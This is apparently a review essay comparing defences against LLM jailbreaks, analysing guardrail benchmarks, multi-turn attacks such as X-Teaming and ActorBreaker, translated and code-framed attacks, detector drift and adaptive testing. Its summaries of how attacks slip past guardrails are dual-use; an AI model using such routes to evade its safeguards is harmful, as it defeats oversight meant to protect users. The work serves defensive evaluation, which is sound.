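Gradient Cuff's average ASR was much lower on Llama-3 (15%) than on Vicuna (41%), but the relative fall was much the same on both models:

$$\frac{23.7 - 15}{23.7} \approx 37\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{62.3 - 41}{62.3} \approx 34\%.$$

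So most of the gap between 15% and 41% comes from the models' different starting points. Gradient Cuff removed about a third of the successful attacks on both models. However, a company that needed an ASR below 20% could use it with Llama-3 but not with Vicuna.

This is a reason not to choose a guardrail from a single leaderboard. A company with a well-trained model mainly needs a guardrail that covers that model's weak spots, while a company with a poorly trained model needs broad coverage. Vicuna and Llama-3 were also fairly old by June 2025, dating from 2023 and April 2024, so neither ranking necessarily applies to newer models.

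### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues call their method a Security-Efficiency-Utility framework. They measure security by ASR and the pass guardrail rate (PGR), efficiency by delay and memory use, and utility by the false positive rate (FPR).

A guardrail's delay depends mostly on how much computation it needs to reach a verdict. Prompt Guard runs a small classifier once. Llama Guard runs a large model but writes only a few words. GuardReasoner runs a large model and writes a chain of reasoning, one token at a time, before the verdict. SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff call the protected model repeatedly, so their delay grows with the number of copies or samples.

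The delay also depends on what the guardrail reads. One that reads only prompts can run in parallel with the protected model, which is how SelfDefend keeps its delay down, but one that reads whole answers can't start until the model has finished. If the chatbot normally shows its answer word by word, it must either hold the answer back until the guardrail has checked it or let the user see part of an answer before the guardrail can block it.

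Llama Guard has seven billion parameters, so at the usual precision of two bytes per parameter it needs about 14 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. Llama-3-8B needs about 16 gigabytes on the same basis, so adding the guard nearly doubles the memory for the whole system. Prompt Guard has fewer than 300 million parameters and needs well under one gigabyte. SmoothLLM needs no second model, but it uses more computing time.

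A guardrail's size would matter less to a large company that protects a model many times larger than Llama-3. Fourteen gigabytes is a small addition to a model that fills several hundred, but it may rule out a guardrail for a model that has to run on a laptop.

The guardrail with the highest false positive rate, 22.1%, wrongly refused 221 of the 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Such refusals would directly affect people with good reasons to use alarming words, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who wants to "kill" a process.

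The highest FPR on ordinary instructions, 8.3%, is large for a service with few attackers. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a guardrail with this FPR that catches every attack would block one attack and about 83 harmless requests out of every 1,000, so almost 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. An operator could raise the threshold, if the guardrail has one, but would then let more attacks through. An ASR and an FPR should therefore be read together, as results of the same setting.

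### How a composite score reverses the order

Wang and colleagues combine the five measures into one score per configuration. Prompt Guard ranks first on this score, and GuardReasoner (Pre) ranks last despite having the lowest average ASR on Llama-3. GuardReasoner (Pre) ranks above Prompt Guard if the score includes only ASR and PGR.

The two guardrails are the same in each of these rankings. Three of the five parts of the score measure resource use or inconvenience, and a small classifier is almost bound to do well on them. An invented example shows how the reversal works. It scores three guardrails from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on every measure: a small one that uses few resources, a large, thorough one, and an empty one that blocks nothing.

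| Invented scores | ASR | PGR | Delay | Memory | FPR | Average of five | ASR and PGR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guardrail | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Large guardrail | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Empty guardrail | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The small guardrail has the higher average across the five measures, but the large one scores higher on security. Let $w$ be the combined weight of the two security measures, with the rest shared equally among the other three. The small guardrail scores $0.4w + 0.9(1-w)$ and the large one scores $w + 0.3(1-w)$, so they are equal at $w = 0.5$. Weighting all five measures equally gives security a weight of 0.4, so the small guardrail scores higher. Someone who gave security a weight of 0.6 would choose the large one.

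The empty guardrail is the more worrying case because it gets full marks on three of the five measures and scores higher overall than the large guardrail, which has the best possible security. A guardrail can therefore score well on this kind of composite while doing very little. One remedy is to set a minimum level of security and then compare the guardrails that reach it on the other measures, which is close to how a company would choose anyway.

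The score includes both ASR and PGR, which are equal for the guard models that read outputs, so it counts one measurement twice for those models. This doesn't explain why the order of Prompt Guard and GuardReasoner (Pre) reverses, because both read prompts.

Prompt Guard might still be a reasonable choice for a service that handles many low-risk requests on cheap hardware. A service whose worst outputs could do serious damage could reasonably accept GuardReasoner's higher resource use. The weights in the composite score reflect one way of making this trade-off.

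### The test on prompt injections

Wang and colleagues also tested the guardrails on 203 prompt injections to see whether they worked across types of attack. An injection need not have a harmful subject. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page instructing a model to drop its task and write a poem, and a guard model that checks for dangerous content would find none. Prompt Guard has an advantage in principle because Meta trained it to recognise injections as well as jailbreaks.

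A guardrail that misses injections may still stop jailbreaks. The set also has only 203 prompts, which gives a pass rate near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between guardrails don't mean much.

### What "no single guardrail" refers to

Wang and colleagues write that "no single guardrail excels across all dimensions", where the dimensions are the measures of security, efficiency and utility. If "excels" means coming first on every measure, the results on Llama-3 prove the claim. GuardReasoner (Pre) had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), so no other configuration could have come first on every measure. But GuardReasoner (Pre) came last on the composite score, which would have been impossible if it had come first on everything.

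The argument does not depend on whether any attack gets past GuardReasoner, because it compares guardrails with each other and not with a fixed standard. A new guardrail could be faster and lighter than all the others, block fewer harmless requests, and have the lowest ASR and PGR, while X-Teaming could still get past it 60% of the time. The quoted sentence would then be false, because this guardrail would excel across all dimensions, but it would still be far from universal.

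Engineers can also respond to the two claims differently. If the trouble is a trade-off, faster hardware or a smaller version of the same guard model may ease it, even without any progress against attacks. If an attack gets through, a faster or smaller guardrail doesn't help, and the defender has to detect something that the guardrail misses.

The comparison's evidence that guardrails fail against an attack comes from the X-Teaming results, not the quoted sentence. Although those results cover one attack method, they are strong evidence that, with Llama-3 as the model, none of the nine guardrails is universal over a class of attacks that includes adaptive conversations.

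## Do other reviews reach the same result?

Other reviews broadly reach the same result. In their 2026 SoK, Xu and colleagues tested a mostly different set of defences and again found a multi-turn attack that got past all of them. Their results also show how much a defence's performance can depend on the model it protects. Other reviewers reach similar conclusions about defences, but from much less direct evidence.

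### Thirteen attacks, five defences

Xu and colleagues' framework, the Security Cube, measures jailbreaks along three axes: the attack, the defence and the judge. For each defence they report the defence success rate (DSR), the change in the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and the extra tokens, memory and time. They made more than 48,000 attack attempts with the 200 HarmBench goals.

The 13 attacks were tested on ten models without any added defence. Defences were added one at a time, and to only two of the ten models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (a small open model released in 2023).

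- SelfReminder adds a short safety instruction to the system prompt.
- Llama Guard classifies the prompt before the protected model sees it.
- Hidden State Guard also checks the prompt. It runs the prompt through a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a classifier examines the hidden states this produces.
- CircuitBreaker is further training that makes the protected model break off when harmful internal states appear.
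- Aligner passes the finished answer to a second model, which rewrites it.

### The best defence and its two gaps

The table shows each defence's DSR in per cent. The averages are plain means over the 13 attacks. ActorBreaker is a multi-turn attack, and MultiJail puts harmful requests into other languages.

| Defence | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama-3 | ActorBreaker, Mistral | ActorBreaker, Llama-3 | MultiJail, Mistral | MultiJail, Llama-3 |
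|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88 | 92 | 32 | 46 | 20 | 49 |
| CircuitBreaker | 71 | 77 | 63 | 24 | 86 | 78 |
| Llama Guard | 69 | 58 | 21 | 52 | 87 | 72 |
| SelfReminder | 31 | 91 | 15 | 62 | 78 | 95 |
| Aligner | 45 | 39 | 65 | 2 | 34 | 51 |

Hidden State Guard has the highest average on both models. For 11 of the 13 attacks, it removed at least 96% of the successes, and often all of them. The exceptions are ActorBreaker and MultiJail. (Xu and colleagues write "nine out of eleven attacks", but their results cover 13.)

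Multiplying the undefended attack success rate (ASR) by 1 − DSR gives the ASR that remains. ActorBreaker succeeded 76% of the time against undefended Mistral, so with Hidden State Guard it still succeeds about $0.76 \times (1 - 0.32)$, or 52%, of the time. The corresponding figure for Llama-3 is 37%. MultiJail still succeeds about 38% of the time on Mistral and 24% on Llama-3.

MultiJail exposes a weakness specific to Hidden State Guard, since Llama Guard, SelfReminder and CircuitBreaker each cut its successes by at least 72% on both models. ActorBreaker is a problem for all five defences. Some did better against it than Hidden State Guard on one model, but none did on both. The lowest ASR against ActorBreaker was about 27% on Mistral, with Aligner, and 26% on Llama-3, with SelfReminder. So at any ASR threshold up to 25%, this one attack beat all five defences on both models.

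This matches the pattern Wang and colleagues found with X-Teaming, though the attack and most of the defences were different. Wang and colleagues also tested ActorBreaker, under the name ActorAttack, but with fixed queries, and it did little damage to Llama-3. Xu and colleagues let it respond to the model, and their defences handled it worse than any other attack they tested. The two groups used different goals and judges, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a long conversation is most dangerous when the attacker can adapt it.

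Xu and colleagues don't explain why Hidden State Guard misses so much of MultiJail. They credit its general success to the way jailbreak prompts change a model's hidden states. In their plots of a deep layer, harmless prompts form one tight group and jailbreak prompts another, but some MultiJail prompts presumably fall outside the jailbreak group. A classifier that learned mostly from English prompts might well fail on translations, though they did not test this explanation. They say that defences of this kind still need tests against attackers who know that hidden states are being monitored and adapt to it.

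### Almost universal over eleven attacks?

If ActorBreaker and MultiJail are excluded, Hidden State Guard meets half of the definition of a universal guardrail, because it keeps the ASR of each of the other 11 attacks below 5% on both models. The other half limits the false positive rate (FPR), which Xu and colleagues did not measure on harmless requests that look dangerous.

Llama-3 was tested with each defence on six ordinary tasks: logic, arithmetic, probability, calculus, graduate-level mathematics and questions about American football. Hidden State Guard, Llama Guard and SelfReminder caused little or no loss of performance, and CircuitBreaker caused a small loss. Aligner reduced performance the most, because its rewriting sometimes spoiled correct answers.

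These tests can detect a defence that makes the model worse at mathematics, but not one that refuses too many questions about medicines, crime or computer security, because they contain no such questions. Wang and colleagues used harmless prompts that a guardrail could easily mistake for harmful ones. Hidden State Guard's near-perfect results on 11 attacks show that it blocks attacks, but we won't know how often it also blocks harmless prompts until someone runs a similar test on it.

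Hidden State Guard's overhead was moderate. It added about 3.2 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.8 seconds and 15 gigabytes for Llama Guard. CircuitBreaker added almost nothing at run time, and SelfReminder added 87 tokens and 1.4 seconds. Aligner was the slowest, at almost 30 seconds, and had the lowest average DSR on Llama-3. No defence came first on every measure here either, because Hidden State Guard was slower than three of the others.

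Xu and colleagues conclude that filters on the prompt work best and that repairs to the answer are inefficient. The results don't fully support either conclusion. Llama Guard, one of the two prompt filters, has a lower average than CircuitBreaker on both models, and it stopped none of the successful jailbreaks from two attacks on Llama-3. The conclusion about repairs rests only on Aligner, which rewrites answers. None of the five defences was an output guardrail that blocks answers instead, which would avoid the long rewriting step and the risk of spoiling a good answer.

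### One reminder, two models

SelfReminder is the clearest example of a defence that works on one model and fails on another. DrAttack, which relies on framing devised by people, succeeded on 31 of the 200 goals against the undefended Llama-3. With the reminder in the system prompt, it succeeded on none, for a DSR of 100%. On Mistral, the reminder's DSR against DrAttack was 0%.

DrAttack is an extreme case of a general pattern. SelfReminder's average DSR was 91% on Llama-3 but 31% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker safety training. Their list of each model's safety measures supports this explanation, with several rounds of training and data cleaning for Llama-3 but only a system prompt for Mistral. A reminder can only prompt a model to apply what it has already learned about refusing.

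On Llama-3, SelfReminder, an instruction that adds little overhead, did about as well as the best guardrail, Hidden State Guard. Each cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 42% to about 5%, and SelfReminder had the lower maximum ASR, at 26% against 37%. On Mistral, Hidden State Guard cut the average from 62% to about 7%, while SelfReminder only reduced it to about 40%. Someone who had tested only on Llama-3 could have concluded that Hidden State Guard did too little to justify its memory use.

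Similar averages can also make a defence seem to transfer better than it does. CircuitBreaker's average DSR is similar on the two models, at 71% and 77%, because large differences on individual attacks cancel out. Its DSR against DrAttack is 23% on Mistral and 97% on Llama-3, while against CodeAttacker, which presents requests as programming tasks, it is 80% on Mistral and 29% on Llama-3.

Hidden State Guard transferred best. For the 11 attacks it handles well, its DSR on the two models never differs by much more than one percentage point. This makes sense because the guard classifies prompts without access to the protected model's internals. Its DSR differs much more for MultiJail, 20% against 49%, possibly because the two models give harmful answers to different prompts. The guard itself probably let the same prompts through in both tests.

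Two models are very few for a claim about transfer, and these two are similar, since both are small, open and from 2023 or 2024. Xu and colleagues tested no defence on the stronger models in their study, so their results don't show whether Hidden State Guard would add anything to a model that already refuses most attacks.

### Ten models without an added defence

The undefended models differ from one another as much as the defences do. The averages below cover all 13 attacks, and the last column gives the ASR of the most effective attack on each model.

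| Model | Year | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 2024 | 17% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2025 | 23% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 2025 | 24% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba) | 2025 | 35% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 2024 | 42% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 2024 | 57% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (OpenAI) | 2023 | 59% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 62% | 99% |
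| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 62% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 2023 | 62% | 91% |

Xu and colleagues see a "qualitative leap" in recent models and name o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most robust. They report an average attack success rate of about 17% for both, although in their own figures Claude's rate is 23%, level with Gemini's. Some attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time on older models almost never worked on o1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

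They suggest three reasons: training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, extensive testing by outside attackers, and several layers of safety measures. These are hypotheses, because the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A later release date is not enough. Qwen3-235B is among the newest models in the test and about 30 times the size of Mistral-7B, but it has the same average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that neither size nor stronger reasoning ensures safety.

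"Undefended" may also be inaccurate for commercial models. Xu and colleagues list guardrails among the safety measures of o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three models with the lowest averages. Anyone who tests such a model through its maker's online service may also be testing the maker's guardrails. Part of the leap may therefore be evidence that guardrails work, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

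Every model still had a serious weakness, because the best attack against each succeeded at least 64% of the time. The best attack varied among the models. The one that worked best on Claude, for example, never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max with the HarmBench goals. No single attack reached a 60% success rate on all ten models, but CodeAttacker passed a 25% threshold, succeeding at least 28% of the time on each.

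To measure how evenly an attack works across models, Xu and colleagues adapted an index that economists use for the concentration of a market. Dividing the attack's success rate on each model by the total of its rates on all $N$ models gives the shares $s_1, \dots, s_N$. The concentration is then

$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2.$$

The index is 1 if the attack works on only one model and $1/N$ if it works equally well on all $N$ models. With ten models the minimum is 0.1, and ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker both score 0.11. The index measures only how evenly an attack succeeds across models, so an attack that succeeded 1% of the time on every model would score 0.1. ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker also succeeded often, averaging 61% and 55%.

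### Did the newer models just know the test?

HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on its goals, deliberately or not. To check for this, Xu and colleagues wrote new goals that overlap little with HarmBench and compared o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on both sets. The gap in average ASR between the two pairs was only slightly smaller on the new goals, at 36 percentage points compared with 40 on HarmBench.

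Xu and colleagues also trained the two weaker models on HarmBench, which cut the models' average attack success rate on it from 60% to 32%, compared with 20% for o1-mini and Claude. They conclude that exposure to the benchmark helps, but that most of the progress comes from better safety work.

The second experiment supports this less well than the paper suggests. Training on HarmBench closed 28 of the 40 points between the pairs, or about 70%. It closed a similar share on the new goals, so the trained models had become harder to jailbreak in general and had not merely memorised the test. But if a developer can get most of the improvement by training on one public benchmark, we can learn little from the gap about the more elaborate methods.

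The results also seem to contain a copying error, because the 13 success rates for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for the retrained Qwen on the new goals.

The results for Qwen2.5-Max show that relying on one set of goals can be misleading. Two attacks that never succeeded against it on HarmBench succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the new goals. Against o1-mini and Claude, the strongest of these attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on both sets, so their resistance to it looks more genuine. However, all ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't be applied to the models companies offered in late 2026.

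### How much a guardrail has to see

ActorBreaker and X-Teaming both spread a request over a conversation. Li and colleagues cover such attacks in their August 2026 SoK. They distinguish cases where a defender can recognise the harmful aim from a single turn, cases where the defender must see a whole conversation (a session), and cases where the defender must link several sessions or branches.

Li and colleagues assign each of their 45 attack methods a minimum amount of context that a defence must examine. A single turn is enough for six methods, 28 require the whole session, and 11 require links between sessions or branches. They conclude that safety mechanisms that look at one turn at a time are "structurally insufficient", which implies that a better classifier would not solve the problem by itself.

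Li and colleagues based this conclusion on analysis and tested no defences. In their experiments, they compared attacks and found that a conversation organised around a harmful aim succeeded more often than one of similar length that simply repeated the request. They did not test attacks that use linked branches or separate sessions, which place the greatest demands on a guardrail.

The argument is convincing for guardrails that check one prompt at a time, but weaker for those that check answers. In most of the 28 methods that stay within one session, the attack succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and an output guardrail can check that text however innocent the earlier conversation looked. The argument is strongest when an attacker collects harmless-looking pieces from separate sessions and combines them elsewhere. In that case no single answer is harmful, and a guardrail that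 blocked the pieces would also block people who want them for ordinary purposes.

Yet Wang and colleagues' output guardrails did not stop X-Teaming either. They may have misclassified harmful text they were given, or they may have needed earlier messages to identify it as harmful. Li and colleagues criticise existing evaluations because, when a defence fails, the usual figures don't show whether it classified badly or had too little information. Running the same guard model on the last message alone and then on the whole conversation could settle the question, but none of the reviews reports such a test.

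A guardrail that needs the whole conversation can still act before the conversation ends. Li and colleagues propose that it update its risk estimate with every message and trigger a review once the evidence passes a threshold. They want testers to measure how early and how steadily it reacts, as well as whether its final judgement is right. They also ask anyone who links sessions to state how they do it and what the drawbacks are.

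### Defences for a whole system

Moia and colleagues take a much wider view in *LLM in the Middle*. They list 47 measures for protecting a system built on a language model, from cleaning the training data to encrypting connections, and match them to 11 strategies that an attacker might use. Jailbreaking the model is only one way to attack such a system. An employee might misuse special access, for instance, or an attacker might put malicious software on the user's device.

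This scheme lists detecting malicious input as useful against only three of the 11 strategies, and detecting malicious output as useful against only two. Even a guardrail that stopped every jailbreak would not address most of the strategies.

Moia and colleagues use the same mark whether a measure reduces the effect of an attack or prevents it completely. They mark training for developers against all 11 strategies, for example, but this doesn't mean that training stops all attacks.

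Moia and colleagues conclude that effective protection should combine several techniques, which security engineers call defence in depth. They base this on the studies they reviewed and on general security practice. The advice is sensible, but they did not measure whether any combination works better than its best single technique.

Dong and colleagues also relied on judgement when they doubted that one method could meet every requirement. All five reviews agree that no single defence is enough, but they mean different things by this, and only two of them tested defences.

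| Review | Universal over what? | Basis for the conclusion on defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | attacks, models, and measures of security, efficiency and utility | own tests of nine guardrails on two models | one multi-turn attack beat every guardrail on Llama-3; none was best on every measure |
| Xu and colleagues | attacks and models | own tests of five defences on two models | one multi-turn attack beat every defence; SelfReminder worked far better on Llama-3 than on Mistral |
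| Li and colleagues | forms of multi-turn attack | analysis, with experiments on attacks only | 39 of 45 attack methods require a view of more than one turn |
| Moia and colleagues | threats to a whole system | published studies and judgement | use several measures together |
| Dong and colleagues | requirements such as safety, privacy and fairness | judgement | one method is unlikely to meet them all |

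## Do guardrails hold against attacks they were not built for?

Guardrails generally do worse on attacks that differ from the ones their developers had in mind. The drop ranges from a few percentage points to almost complete failure, depending on how different the attack is. The two SoKs that tested defences can't measure this drop well, because they used published attacks that a guardrail's developers may have used in training. Wang and colleagues, for instance, took 1,000 prompts from JailbreakHub, a public collection of jailbreaks people had shared online.

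Overfitting, drift and adaptation can each make a guardrail fail on a new attack.

A guardrail classifier can overfit because it learns whatever separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts in its training examples, which is often wording. The jailbreaks that Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) studied in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* often mentioned OpenAI, ethics or guidelines. A classifier could do well on such prompts by detecting those words but miss jailbreaks without them.

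Drift is a change in the attacks people use. Developers train their models to refuse popular jailbreaks, people move on to others, and after a few months the mix of attacks on the guardrail has changed. This happens even if nobody knows the guardrail exists. Drift matters only because guardrails overfit. It would not harm a guardrail that recognised a harmful request in any wording.

A guardrail could catch every prompt in a set it had never seen and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it specifically, by probing it and revising the attack.

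### Leaving out one type of attack

To test for overfitting, researchers can train a guardrail on some types of attack and test it on another type. Hawkins and colleagues did this with 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from two existing collections. Their classifier was a version of BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. When they instead split the data at random, so that every type could appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average over 30 runs.

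They then trained the classifier without any jailbreaks of one type and tested it on that type, repeating this for five types. The classifier caught 96% of the role-play prompts, 96% to 100% of the prompts in three types that claim special privileges, and 92% of the prompts that make a moral case for breaking the rules.

Hawkins and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for this test, but their accuracy figures put an upper limit on it. About one in ten test prompts was a jailbreak, and the rest were ordinary. With an accuracy of about 99% or more, the classifier can have blocked at most about 1% of the ordinary prompts.

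These are good results, but the types left out of training were not very new to the classifier. The three privilege types resemble one another, so leaving one out still left two similar types in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled most of the jailbreaks with a second classifier that was only a little over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the missing type probably stayed in the training set under another label. All the jailbreaks were in readable English. Moral appeals, the most distinct type, had the most misses, which suggests that performance would have dropped further on attacks less like the training data.

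An attack can also change the form of a request without changing its content. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a test that applied ten types of jailbreak to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts, producing 18,790 altered prompts. Four existing guardrails, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, were less effective on the altered prompts than on the originals.

### Testing on later attacks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a detector's performance changes as new jailbreaks appear. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on the first month and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

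Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector every week on that week's prompts, using either correct labels supplied by people or the detector's own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when the threshold is set to give the stated FPR.

| Detector | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
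| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's prompts were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly. It worked less well when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when all the labels were correct.

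The dataset probably understates drift. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing from 76 templates, according to each template's popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website at the time, and adding a different harmful request to each jailbreak. Many of the later test prompts therefore reused a template that the detector had already seen. The researchers also studied only single messages and assumed that attackers don't know about the detector.

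In a second test, Piet and colleagues tried the weekly retrained detector on unfamiliar attacks, using prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two search programs whose output did not appear in the dataset. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. Further self-labelling can't be relied on to fix this, because a detector that labels nine tenths of a new attack as harmless will train on those mistakes.

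For such cases they built a monitor that checks what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tests that jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. It caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. On the main dataset, with a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks and 95.9% of those that had produced harmful output. The monitor did worse than the detector on familiar attacks but much better on unfamiliar ones.

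### Public prompts and new ones

A benchmark score is less informative if the guardrail's developers trained on the benchmark. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B from 51.1% to 24.8%.

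Some of these falls in accuracy come largely from a change in the mix of prompts. Accuracy counts harmful and harmless prompts together, and by Young's totals about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that lets most prompts through, as Llama Guard 3 8B did, therefore scores higher on the public set. The published figures imply that Llama Guard caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it shows little or no drop against attacks. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting attacks, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones.

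Even so, the new prompts may exaggerate the problem. Young wrote them in styles expected to get past guardrails, and some are hard to call harmful. One asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information), a question that a guardrail should arguably allow.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, but a guardrail that guessed at random would lose none. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did best on this measure, losing only 6.5 percentage points, yet it caught just half of the harmful prompts and blocked a third of the harmless ones.

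In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected six threats that got past one guardrail between April and June 2026 and tested eight other guard models on them. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that employs several of the researchers, sells the guardrail. Three of the threats were new forms of jailbreak, and three were kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not covered.

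The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guardrail misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 93, 86 and 78 on the new forms, within the range of 68 to 96 it scored on six general benchmarks. On the new kinds of content, it scored 63 for help with gambling, 55 for misinformation about physical dangers and 21 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty. No other static guard model scored above 28 in this last category.

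The territorial category is a poor test of generalisation. Whether a statement about a disputed border is forbidden depends on the operator's rules, and a guard model can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. Ming and colleagues also chose threats that current guardrails struggle with, so the low scores are unsurprising.

Their results also show that an unfamiliar form can make a guardrail too strict. Before its update, Sangfor's guardrail caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones, a problem that counting only missed attacks would not have revealed.

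### A detector that calls itself universal

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls its system a "universal detection framework". Like SmoothLLM, the system relies on attacks being more fragile than ordinary requests. It makes eight slightly altered versions of an input, sends them to the protected model, and treats the input as an attack if the answers differ too much.

The dataset contains eight types of jailbreak and seven types of prompt injection. Twelve of the 15 use only text, and three also use images. Zhang and colleagues tested the text attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the image attacks on MiniGPT-4, an open model that accepts images. They kept only the attacks that worked on these models.

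| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks / harmless inputs | 4,000 / 6,000 | 400 / 600 |
| Accuracy | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Attacks caught | 86.1% | 88.3% |
| FPR (worked out from the other figures) | about 14% | about 21% |

JailGuard was more accurate than every method Zhang and colleagues compared it with. The best of the others on text, a version of SmoothLLM, reached 74.3%. But a chatbot that refused one harmless request in seven would annoy its users, and JailGuard's results were uneven across attacks. It detected more than 70% of the attempts for ten of the 12 text attacks, but missed at least 30% for each of the other two. Calling it universal over those 12 attacks would mean accepting that miss rate in the worst case.

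The same method works, though imperfectly, on jailbreaks and injections and on text and images, so the results support calling it "universal" in that sense. They don't show that it works across the models it might protect, because Zhang and colleagues tested one model for each kind of input and recommend retuning the settings for any other.

The results also do not show that JailGuard works on unseen attacks. Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using 70% of the dataset and then reported results for the whole dataset, so all 15 types of attack could influence the settings. This probably inflated the scores less than training a large classifier on the same data would have, because JailGuard has so few settings to choose. Still, the researchers acknowledge that it may fail on unseen attacks.

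In a small test of adaptation, JailGuard's developers altered 200 attack prompts to mislead the step that picks out suspicious passages. Detection by the component most affected fell from 90% to 84%. This shows some resistance to one trick the developers thought of, but not how JailGuard would do against someone who kept trying new ones.

### What a fair adaptive test has to fix

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the published defences it examined failed against attacks adapted to them. Such results depend on how strong an attacker the testers assume, so a fair test has to state that assumption in advance.

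The first consideration is how much the attacker knows. They might see only whether a request was refused, know how the guardrail works, or have a copy to experiment on. Security engineers usually assume that the design will leak and that only a few things, such as passwords or random choices, will stay secret. A guardrail that works only while its design is secret may still be useful, but its developers should disclose this limitation.

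A comparison has to use the same number of tries for every guardrail. That number also limits what a tester can conclude when no attack succeeds. If an attack has a 3% success rate, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. A tester who sees no success in 100 tries can therefore rule out rates much above 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

Effort is different from the number of tries, because one try may take a second of computing and another a day of an expert's work. A tester who spends a week attacking one guardrail and an hour attacking another will probably rank them wrongly. Developers who test their own guardrail also have little reason to spend a week attacking it.

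Finally, the tester needs a stopping rule, such as stopping at the first success or after a fixed budget. Without one, a tester can stop as soon as the result looks right. Stopping at the first success also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who fails 100 times still has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of at least one false success. A second judge should check the answer that ended each search.

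The guardrail's settings also need to be the same in the attack test as in the test that measures the FPR.

### Updating a guardrail instead

Perhaps a guardrail doesn't have to stop new attacks in advance if its operator can update it quickly. The difference is again one of word order:

$$\exists G \; \forall a: \text{ASR}(a, G) \le e \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall a \; \exists G: \text{ASR}(a, G) \le e.$$

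A universal guardrail has to stop every attack. An operator who relies on updates needs only a guardrail that works for each attack, which can differ from one attack to the next. But each update has to arrive in time, keep the false positive rate low and preserve the protection against older attacks.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with six types of attack, one of them multi-turn. They gave each defence a few successful attacks of each type. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per type, and the defence learned from these. The best of the five methods retrained Llama Guard 2 on the variations and harmless queries.

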